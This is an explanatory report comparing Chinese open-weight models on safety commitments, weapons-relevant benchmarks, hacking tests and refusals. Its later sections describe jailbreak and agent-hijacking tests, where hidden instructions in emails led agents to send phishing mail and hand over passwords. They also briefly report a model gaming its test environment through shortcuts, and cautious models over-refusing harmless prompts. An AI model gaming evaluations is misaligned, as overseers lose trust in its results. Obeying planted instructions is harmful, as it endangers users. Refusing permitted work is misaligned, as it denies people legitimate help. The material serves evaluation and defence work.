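Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to assess severe risks before deployment, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised to disclose publicly how they carried out these commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign at Seoul.

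Zhipu (Z.ai) missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework under the Seoul commitments. In December 2025, the evaluator METR compared companies' published frontier safety policies and found twelve, none from a Chinese company. Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 is consistent with the aims of the Seoul commitments, but the company has not published a risk threshold, so outsiders cannot check whether the model stayed below one.

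Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close ties to the government. They promised to test their models with simulated attacks before release, protect data, and be more open about their models' abilities and limits. The text resembles the Seoul commitments in several places, but it doesn't require companies to publish risk thresholds, and almost any disclosure would satisfy the promise to be more open.

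Company frameworks are more specific. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 addresses a weakness of the R1 disclosure by requiring tests without service-level safeguards. DeepSeek published the policy months after releasing V4, so the policy doesn't show which tests V4 went through. Its value will depend on whether DeepSeek publishes results for its next models, since a company can follow a testing policy without publishing any scores.

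### Transparency indices

Two indices compare developers more broadly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and information sharing. The grades partly reflect how well a company manages risk. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, measures only openness, so a company can get a point for clearly disclosing something alarming. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about training data, computing power, model capabilities, risks and the use of their products after release.

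These are the results from the editions of December 2025:

| Developer | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | D | 32 |
| Alibaba | D− | 26 |
| Z.ai | D | Not scored |
| Moonshot | Not graded | Not scored |
| Anthropic | C+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 35 |
| Meta | D | 31 |

These scores predate the GLM-5.3 delay and DeepSeek's risk policy, both of which could raise a grade for risk assessment or safety frameworks. Neither index is a good guide to biological risk. Most of the Transparency Index covers other topics, so a developer could gain many points by describing its energy use or data suppliers without testing for weapons knowledge.

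Critics often object that such indices reward companies for publishing in English and in a format that Western companies invented. Chinese companies answer to regulators through filings that the public never sees, and long voluntary policies on catastrophic risk are largely a Western custom. The Future of Life Institute conceded part of this in its July 2025 edition, noting that self-governance and information sharing are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that companies may rely less on voluntary policies where the state already regulates AI.

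This is a fair criticism of the AI Safety Index, which gives credit for written frameworks and public statements of intent. It is a weaker criticism of the Transparency Index, where DeepSeek scored one point above Meta and three below OpenAI, while scores among American companies alone ranged from 14 for xAI to 95 for IBM. Filings with a Chinese regulator are also no substitute for disclosure to the foreign users who download the weights, and the standards behind those filings focus mainly on banned content.

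The objection is weakest against STREAM. A developer can state the number of questions, the model version and the active safeguards in Chinese as easily as in English, and many of the criteria take only a few sentences to meet. Chinese developers already publish long technical reports in English, and Z.ai's notes on its hacking tests are detailed enough for a reader to see that generation speed affected the ranking. Comparable notes on biology could use the same format, though they would need different experts and more redaction.

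## How much weapons-relevant knowledge the models show

The best Chinese open-weight models of mid-2026 answered hard science questions almost as well as leading American models. A year earlier, models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had outscored human experts on multiple-choice questions related to biological and chemical weapons. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem of how much a model could help someone make a weapon, because most of the tests don't involve laboratory work.

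### Four things to measure

General science ability is skill at hard problems in biology, chemistry and physics, most of which are unrelated to weapons. Troubleshooting skill is the ability to work out why a laboratory procedure failed. It is dual-use because vaccine researchers and weapon makers face many of the same practical problems. Weapons-related knowledge consists of facts closely related to weapons work, such as how past weapons programmes operated. Real help, or uplift, is the difference a model makes to what a person can do in a laboratory.

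| What a test measures | What the model or person does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General science ability | Solves graduate-level or olympiad problems | GPQA Diamond, FrontierScience |
| Troubleshooting skill | Finds the mistake in a laboratory procedure | BioLP-Bench, ProtocolQA, Virology Capabilities Test |
| Weapons-related knowledge | Answers questions on subjects close to weapons work | WMDP-Bio, WMDP-Chem |
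| Real help | Attempts a task with or without the model | Uplift studies |

### General science and the eight-month lag

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a statistical method from school testing. The method treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every student has an ability, θ, and every question has a difficulty, δ. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

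P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the successes and failures. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. CAISI weighted the five fields equally.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so V4 Pro's odds on any task were about 14 times lower (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). By this formula, V4 Pro would have a 39% chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 would solve 90% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

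Using the same method, CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, roughly six months before GLM-5.2.

A single ability score hides differences between fields, and the Chinese models did much better in science than in software. These are some of CAISI's results from July, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
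| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice biology, chemistry and physics questions written by specialists with PhDs. It includes only questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. From FrontierScience, CAISI used the olympiad-style problems, which need a short written answer.

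GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 score within one point of each other on GPQA, which is less than the margin of error. GPT-5.5 answered only about eight more of the test's 198 questions correctly than GLM-5.2. Scores above 90% leave little room for stronger models to score higher, but the gap was still only about five points on FrontierScience, where scores are further from the maximum. V4 Pro also roughly matched Opus 4.6 on both science tests in April, only two months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The eight-month estimate therefore probably overstates how far V4 Pro trailed in science.

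Both science tests are public, however, so some of their questions may have leaked into training data, and a model can score well by memorising the answers. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months before it. In CAISI's evaluation, it did worse on some tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including PortBench, which CAISI has never published. Leaked questions could explain this gap, but DeepSeek could also have chosen benchmarks that flattered its model. CAISI avoided such selective reporting by choosing its tests before it saw any results.

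CAISI's 2026 reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no test of weapons-specific knowledge. The older science benchmarks in its statistical model, such as Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro, are general exams. The closest test, a private set of sensitive biology questions that CAISI put to GLM-5.2, measured compliance rather than knowledge. CAISI may have tested weapons knowledge without publishing the results, and a government agency would have good reasons for that.

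### Hacking as a comparison

Governments have published much more about hacking. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The estimate is based on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and simulated attacks against whole networks. The open models were also much cheaper to run. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, so someone using V4 Pro could make many more attempts for the same money.

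In the joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that Z.ai also used for GLM-5.3. K3 earned that score through credit for intermediate steps. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks. On a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts.

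UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. This caution is well founded because testers, and developers who want to train a model to hack, can run an attack on a computer and see within hours whether it works. Biology has no equally fast and cheap check. The two fields may therefore progress at different speeds, and biology testers have to rely more on written questions.

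### Shanghai AI Laboratory's biology and chemistry tests

The most detailed public biology and chemistry scores for Chinese models come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Its report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, including two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba, but none from Moonshot or Z.ai. The laboratory finished testing in July 2025.

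Its researchers used two main tests of troubleshooting. BioLP-Bench has 800 laboratory procedures, each with an inserted mistake that would ruin the experiment. The model has to find the mistake and describe it in its own words, and another model grades the answer. ProtocolQA is a multiple-choice test in which the model reads about a procedure and a disappointing result, then picks the change most likely to fix the problem.

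The researchers tested weapons-related knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions written as a safe stand-in for dangerous material. The biology part has 1,273 questions on subjects such as virus engineering and historical weapons programmes, and the chemistry part has 408. WMDP's developers removed the most sensitive questions before publishing it, so a high score shows knowledge of the surrounding field more than knowledge of how to build a weapon.

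The table gives some of the scores, in percent correct. "Reasoning" means that the model worked through the problem step by step before answering.

| | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Chem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 20.9 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 11.4 | 48.1 | 84.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 18.9 | 63.0 | 83.4 | 67.2 |
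| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 15.4 | 46.3 | 82.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9 | 19.4 | 73.5 | 53.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.8 | 87.7 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 30.3 | 73.2 | 87.1 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.0 | 69.4 | 85.2 | 79.4 |

On WMDP-Bio, every model outscored the experts, and DeepSeek-R1 came within two points of the best American model. DeepSeek's models did even better in chemistry, where only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher. So by mid-2025, the leading Chinese open models showed about as much knowledge as their closed rivals on the subjects WMDP covers.

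The comparison with experts is weaker evidence of the models' knowledge than it seems. The biology baseline comes from two people who worked without reference materials. The test has over a thousand questions, and one person rarely knows every subfield it covers, while a language model is trained on some text about all of them. WMDP has also been public since 2024, so some models may have been trained on its questions.

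A good WMDP score may reflect textbook knowledge with little practical understanding of laboratory work. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that runs on an ordinary gaming computer, beat the experts on WMDP-Bio by 13 points. But it scored 19.4% on ProtocolQA, about the same as guessing, and found fewer than one in ten of the mistakes in BioLP-Bench.

The format of a test also affects scores. DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched the experts on ProtocolQA, which is multiple-choice, but got only about half their score on BioLP-Bench, where it had to find the mistake without answer options. BioLP-Bench is probably the better guide to practical usefulness, because someone with a failed experiment doesn't have a list of fixes that is sure to include the right one. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both beat the experts on BioLP-Bench, but no Chinese model came close.

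The two Qwen3-32B rows are for the same weights, so the stored knowledge is the same in both. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the model's ProtocolQA score by 17 points and its WMDP-Bio score by half a point. DeepSeek-R1 has a similar lead over DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. Better reasoning evidently helps a model use what it already knows, so a developer could use post-training to make a model much more useful in a laboratory while barely changing its score on a test of recall.

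Refusals also affect WMDP scores, because a model gets no credit for a question it declines to answer, even if it could have answered correctly. This may explain why, in the laboratory's results, Claude Sonnet 4 scored about eight points lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on WMDP-Chem when neither model used reasoning, but much higher on BioLP-Bench, which contains ordinary laboratory procedures. The lower score probably does not reflect a loss of chemistry knowledge. If American models refuse more WMDP questions than Chinese ones, the benchmark will overstate the Chinese models' relative knowledge.

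Testers can avoid this problem by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a test, for which OpenAI supplied an unreleased variant with no biological safeguards. With an open-weight model, testers can make such a variant themselves. CAISI has not done so in its capability tests of Chinese models. It turned off the American companies' external filters but didn't remove the refusals trained into every model. Those refusals have little effect on GPQA results, since hardly any model would refuse a physics question, but they would greatly affect a test of weapons knowledge.

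The models are also probably more capable than the laboratory's results suggest. Its researchers gave them no search engine or other tools, although several of the biology tests were designed for models that have them. On a test of reading DNA and protein sequences, DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.1% and experts 79.0%. Software for analysing sequences might have closed much of that gap. Scores can also depend on the prompt. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lost 5 to 10% on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

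### Green, yellow and red zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory uses its scores to sort models into three zones. Green-zone models are suitable for routine release with continued monitoring, yellow-zone models need stronger protections and controlled deployment, and red-zone models should not be developed or deployed further until their developers have reduced the risk. The laboratory found no models in the red zone, but in biology and chemistry it could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone.

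For troubleshooting, the researchers set the yellow line at the experts' average error rate on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA:

(61.6% + 21.0%) / 2 = 41.3%.

None of the models tested had an error rate low enough to cross the threshold. o4-mini came closest, with an average of 45%, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%. But the researchers made little effort to draw out the models' best performance, and they thought a more determined user might already get a model past the threshold.

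The yellow line for dangerous biological knowledge is harder to interpret because it combines knowledge with refusals. A model's score is the average of four numbers, which are its error rate on WMDP-Bio, its error rate at predicting whether proteins are toxic, and its refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. Any score under 55% puts a model in the yellow zone. DeepSeek-R1's works out at 40%:

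(13.7% + 11.6% + 84.5% + 50.4%) / 4 ≈ 40%.

Nearly all of R1's score comes from refusals. If someone retrained R1 so that it never refused, its score would fall to about 6%, but its knowledge of biology would not change. A hosted model and a downloadable one with the same score can therefore pose very different risks.

A developer also can't provide "controlled deployment" for a model whose weights are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of guidelines from Concordia AI and Z.ai. They argue that the same dual-use ability is more likely to lead to misuse once the weights are public, so developers should respond to warning signs at a lower level of capability than they would for a closed model. The framework takes its red and yellow lines from a companion document by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory.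 By this reasoning, the laboratory's 41.3% line for troubleshooting, which makes no allowance for open weights, is too lenient for a model like DeepSeek-R1.

In February 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory released version 1.5 of its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It tested newer models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for hacking, manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, but did not repeat the biology and chemistry tests.

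### Concordia AI's newer results

More recent evidence comes from Concordia AI's public platform, which tracks the risks of leading models. The first edition, in late 2025, covered 15 developers and four kinds of risk, including biological and chemical. Concordia used several of the same tests as Shanghai AI Laboratory and found that four models scored above experts on BioLP-Bench. It launched version 2.0 on 19 July 2026 and reported in August, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as several models crossed a key threshold.

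Concordia's risk index reflects both capability and safety, so it can rise because models know more about weapons or because they refuse less. In the first edition, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk indices even though they included some of the most capable models. The index helps identify models that need attention, but readers need the capability scores to judge weapons knowledge.

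Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the updated V4 Pro that DeepSeek released on 13 August 2026, four months after CAISI's test. According to it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), DeepSeek briefly advertised the update as much better as an agent, meaning at carrying out long tasks with tools. Concordia treated capability and safeguards separately, and compared the update with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

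In biology, DeepSeek's V4 Pro beat human baselines on some tests. Concordia concluded that the model might reduce the knowledge needed for certain dual-use tasks, such as fixing failed experiments and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. A year earlier, DeepSeek-R1 scored far below experts on interpreting sequences, at least without tools, so DeepSeek's models have probably improved in this area. In chemistry, V4 Pro showed considerable knowledge but did not match the strongest models tested on difficult reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds.

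Concordia rated V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of both the best closed models and the best open-weight ones in all five areas it examined. The open-weight models in the comparison were GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so at least one of them presumably did better than V4 Pro in biology, though Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 has no biology results and the British and American governments tested K3 only for hacking.

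DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, which may cast doubt on the finding that DeepSeek's model is less dangerous than its competitors'. Concordia says that it agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The assessment also includes many findings unfavorable to DeepSeek, such as its model's poor resistance to jailbreaks.

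Concordia checked whether benchmark questions had leaked into V4 Pro's training data and searched its test records for cases in which the model had refused a capability test, recognised that it was being tested, or found an unintended shortcut. The model showed some tendency to look up answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though few exact shortcuts were available. But Concordia had only API access, so it could not retrain the model to remove its refusals. If V4 Pro held back on some questions, its scores could understate its knowledge.

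### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer than WMDP to measuring the practical knowledge that worries biosecurity specialists. SecureBio developed it with support from the AI Safety Fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the question behind the test is whether leading models could enable malicious people to do dangerous virology work. The test covers practical problems in working with viruses. Researchers pass much of the relevant knowledge to one another, and it seldom appears in textbooks.

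*AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, an article from 2025, reports that AI systems outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory protocols. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or GLM on the Virology Capabilities Test are hard to find, though they would be better evidence of the risk than another GPQA score.

SecureBio has since launched a public dashboard that tracks models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures of biological capability and safeguards. SecureBio reports that leading models have passed expert baselines and are still improving. The dashboard also combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same statistical approach as a well-known index of general AI ability. An index like this could measure how far each Chinese developer trails in biology alone, which CAISI's eight-month estimate does not.

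Without such a measure, the lag in biology can only be inferred. UK AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform experts with PhDs at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. That finding is about the best models in general, most of which are American and closed. Chinese open-weight models have trailed by several months on most public measures, and by less on general science. They are probably not still years behind in biology, though a model whose developer deliberately limited its biological knowledge could be an exception.

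### From test scores to help in a laboratory

Even an excellent score on the Virology Capabilities Test would not show how much a model helps a person. Shanghai AI Laboratory acknowledges that an uplift study would measure this most directly, and that its automated tests are only a substitute. None of the assessments of Chinese models by CAISI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI includes an uplift study.

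A model's correct answers on a test may not be enough for a beginner to complete an experiment. A test supplies the question, while a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which of twenty steps to ask about. A model that scores 77% on ProtocolQA also gets almost a quarter of the questions wrong, and someone without training may follow its mistakes as confidently as its correct advice. Experiments also require manual skill, which a beginner can't get just by reading a model's description of a technique.

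A model can also be more helpful in conversation than its test score would indicate. A user can report what happened, upload a photograph if the model accepts images, and ask again. Someone with relevant training can correct the model's errors and may need help with only one or two difficult steps. The laboratory's report draws on expert opinion that troubleshooting help could matter to novices, skilled individuals and small groups, but its biology and chemistry experiments tested only the models, so this is still a hypothesis about people.

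The tests also cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. Shanghai AI Laboratory divides the path to a biological attack into six stages: forming the idea, design, acquiring materials, production, release and amplifying the effects. It links its knowledge tests mainly to the first two stages and its troubleshooting tests to production. A model could therefore get top marks even if it could not help with the other stages.

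Specialists disagree about how much weight to give the scores. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models have quickly reached the top of every publicly described biology benchmark, including those meant to capture practical laboratory skill. Because the benchmarks leave out many real-world complications, Epoch AI finds it hard to say how dangerous this makes the models. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, by Turner (2026), who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, examines how far the tests' measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

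Low test scores are still more useful than high ones. If a model can't find a mistake in a written procedure even when testers have done their best to draw out its abilities, it is unlikely to be much help to a beginner in the lab. DeepSeek-V3's score of 11.4% on BioLP-Bench was therefore mildly reassuring, although DeepSeek had already released a model built on the same base that reasoned better. High scores can't show that a model is dangerous, but they remove that reassurance. DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro has now passed human baselines on some of the biology tests that Concordia AI ran.

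## What the models refuse, and whether refusals last

A model that can explain how to fix a failed virology experiment may still refuse to do so. Whether it refuses depends heavily on how a user asks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking questions CAISI sent it in 2026, but it never refused when CAISI had it work on attacks against real software flaws.

### Plain requests, jailbreaks and changed weights

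A refusal rate means little unless the reader knows how the model was tested. The simplest test is to make dangerous requests in plain words and count how often the model refuses. Testers can also add a jailbreak to the same requests, or alter the model's weights before making them. The same model can refuse most plain requests, far fewer with a jailbreak, and none once someone has altered its weights.

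Refusing direct requests deters people who ask on impulse. It also helps a company that builds a homework app on a downloaded model and doesn't want the app to discuss nerve agents with children. It does much less to stop someone willing to spend an evening rewording the request. Resistance to jailbreaks helps against rewording, but not against someone who can alter the weights or find an already altered copy.

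Persistence matters more with a downloaded model than with a hosted one. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request with probability *r* each time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets an answer is

1 − *r*^*n*.

If a model has a 90% chance of refusing each request, independently of the others, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one answer, and fifty give more than 99%. These figures are too high, because a model that has refused one wording will often refuse a similar one. But someone with a downloaded copy can keep asking indefinitely, whereas a host can close an account after a few suspicious requests.

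### DeepSeek in 2025

The first prominent claim about a Chinese model and biological weapons came from a competitor. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other model in Anthropic's bioweapons safety tests. He said it had no blocks at all against producing information that people can't easily find through Google or in textbooks. He also said the model was probably not dangerous yet, but later ones might be.

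Amodei gave no scores or sample questions, so outsiders can't check the claim. Anthropic sells rival models, and Amodei was campaigning at the time for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The statement also concerns what the model was willing to say, and a model that answers every question about a pathogen can still get many of the answers wrong.

CAISI published firmer evidence on 30 September 2025, from tests of three DeepSeek models (the original R1, the May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). In the jailbreak test, CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique and counted how many they responded to. R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94%, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's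 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

A gap that wide can't be a sampling accident, and because the technique was common, DeepSeek could have trained its models to resist it. But NIST's announcement has no separate figure for biology, and 94% is the share of requests that got a response, which could include vague or useless ones. The figures also come from only one technique, so a model trained to resist it would do well on this test even if another technique would work.

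When asked plainly, R1-0528 refused 84.5% of one set of harmful science requests and 50.4% of another in Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests. The laboratory and CAISI used different requests, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of the jailbreak. A reader who saw only the 84.5% would have thought far too well of the model, and one who saw only CAISI's 94% might have concluded that DeepSeek had done no safety training. The laboratory's results are also hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim of no blocks whatsoever. DeepSeek may have strengthened its safety training between January and May, or Anthropic may have asked about subjects that DeepSeek had overlooked.

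The US government presented the CAISI results as an argument for American technology. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Lutnick oversees CAISI, so his interest in the outcome is a reason to scrutinize the results more closely, but DeepSeek's own evidence supports the main finding. The company warned in its *Nature* paper on R1 about what a jailbroken copy could produce, and Concordia AI, which DeepSeek paid to assess V4 Pro in 2026, also found poor resistance to jailbreaks.

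### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 explains its method much more fully. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests, each a single message with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. They covered planning attacks, writing attack code, sabotage and evading common defences. CAISI sent each request without a jailbreak, then repeated the test with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model being tested. A grading model judged whether each answer fully complied. CAISI also measured how detailed each answer was by the share of a list of relevant keywords it contained.

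GLM-5.2 fully complied with only a small share of the hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak. The share with a jailbreak may be too high, because choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks tends to exaggerate a model's weakness. Suppose each jailbreak has a true success rate of 10% and is tested on 30 requests. Each would succeed about three times on average, but if the results were independent, the best of the 30 jailbreaks would succeed nearly seven times on average, for an apparent success rate of about 22%. The exaggeration is smaller in practice because similar jailbreaks tend to succeed on the same requests, and it disappears if the testers choose the jailbreak on one set of requests and score it on another.

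In CAISI's biology testing, GLM-5.2 complied with sensitive requests much more often than the American models, both with and without a jailbreak, and its answers contained more relevant detail. But it complied less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI's comparison models for safeguards included DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, so Chinese developers evidently differ in how they train refusals, and a result for one shouldn't be generalized to the others.

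The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, in both hacking and biology. CAISI explains that a model may respond to a jailbreak without saying anything useful. It may answer in general terms, or follow the prompt's odd instructions and neglect the question. A test that counts only whether the model responded would record this as a successful attack. Some of the responses behind DeepSeek's 94% could also have lacked useful content, though R1-0528 may have given fuller answers than GLM-5.2 did.

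CAISI's biology test doesn't score accuracy, so a procedure that would fail can score as well as one that would work if it mentions all the right terms. A beginner who followed the failing procedure might waste months. The test therefore shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing than American models to discuss sensitive biology, but not how much its answers would help. But GLM-5.2 scored close to those models on general science, so it would be unwise to assume that its answers are mostly wrong.

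CAISI measured agent hijacking separately. In a hijacking attack, a third party hides instructions in an email or document, hoping that a user's AI agent will read and obey them. NIST reported in 2025 that agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those based on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. GLM-5.2 did far better. None of the 31 public attacks hijacked it, and it withstood more rounds of an automated search for new attacks than other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American models. Resistance to hijacking protects the model's own user, but it has little bearing on biological weapons, where the danger is a user who gives harmful instructions.

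### Refusing a question and refusing a task

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten attack-building tasks from ExploitBench. Each task allowed up to 300 messages, and the model never refused to continue. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious.

Other testers have found the same pattern. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing a TechCrunch report, describes a study of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it.

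SaferAI's result appears to conflict with CAISI's finding that the model refused most hacking requests. The type of request probably explains the difference. Each of CAISI's 30 questions stated a bad purpose, whereas benchmark tasks usually read like ordinary technical work, and dual-use biology tasks by definition also have a legitimate purpose. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse requests that sound malicious, more than requests for work that could be dangerous. That would stop users who say they intend harm, but few serious attackers have reason to say so.

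Moonshot's Kimi K3 behaved similarly in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI report that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks or break into simulated networks. They did not test its refusals in biology. CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, so GLM-5.2 is the only recent Chinese flagship model for which CAISI has published a dedicated safeguards assessment.

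Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai designed GLM-5.3's new protections to distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity and authorised security testing. This is difficult because a student, a security team or a criminal can send the same request, and the model can't check who sent it.

Early evidence suggests that Z.ai's new training was not robust. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.2 had resisted public jailbreaks moderately well in CAISI's tests in July. But those tests used single questions with a stated malicious purpose, so the two results don't necessarily mean that refusals got worse between versions.

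CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026. Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The assessment is about cyber capabilities, so CAISI's most recent detailed evidence on biology refusals in the GLM series is still its July tests of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3's biology refusals could be better or worse than GLM-5.2's, because post-training for one kind of task can change how a model behaves on others.

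Models that refuse too much can also hinder defenders. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the OpenAI breach in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can later stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as ransomware gangs can. The argument for open defensive tools is stronger in hacking than in biology, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix a software flaw before an attacker finds it, while hospitals can't protect patients against a new pathogen that quickly.

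### BioTIER's comparison of 52 models

SecureBio's BioTIER is the broadest public comparison of refusals in biology. SecureBio ran its 542 prompts on 52 models from 10 developers. The models date from 2022 to 2026 and include small and large models with open and closed weights. SecureBio scored refusals on the 398 prompts in the highest-risk and dual-use tiers together, and tested the harmless tier separately.

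Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. The best open-weight model refused less than half of them. Many of the models with low rates were old or small, which makes them less worrying. But SecureBio found that no open-weight model had a refusal rate close to those of the strictest closed models.

Open models must have answered some of the most dangerous prompts. If the score is a simple share of the 398 prompts, a model that refused less than half refused at most 198. Even if all of those refusals fell in the highest-risk group, the model still answered at least 51 of the 249 prompts that SecureBio thinks no model should answer for anyone. The number is probably higher, because the model would also have refused some prompts on dual-use research.

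Whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts is more debatable. A developer might reasonably decide that students and researchers should be able to discuss a published study with an AI model, even if some of the content is sensitive. But an open-weight developer has to apply the same policy to everyone. SecureBio assumes in its scoring that such a developer should refuse, so a low score may partly reflect a different judgement about this trade-off.

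Almost every model answered almost all of the harmless biology prompts, and even the lowest scorer answered 75%. When cautious models refused a harmless prompt, it usually bordered on a dangerous subject. More cautious models tended to answer somewhat fewer harmless prompts, but SecureBio thinks a clearer definition of dangerous knowledge could reduce this effect. A Chinese developer could therefore raise its refusal rate on the most dangerous prompts without making its model much less helpful to biology students.

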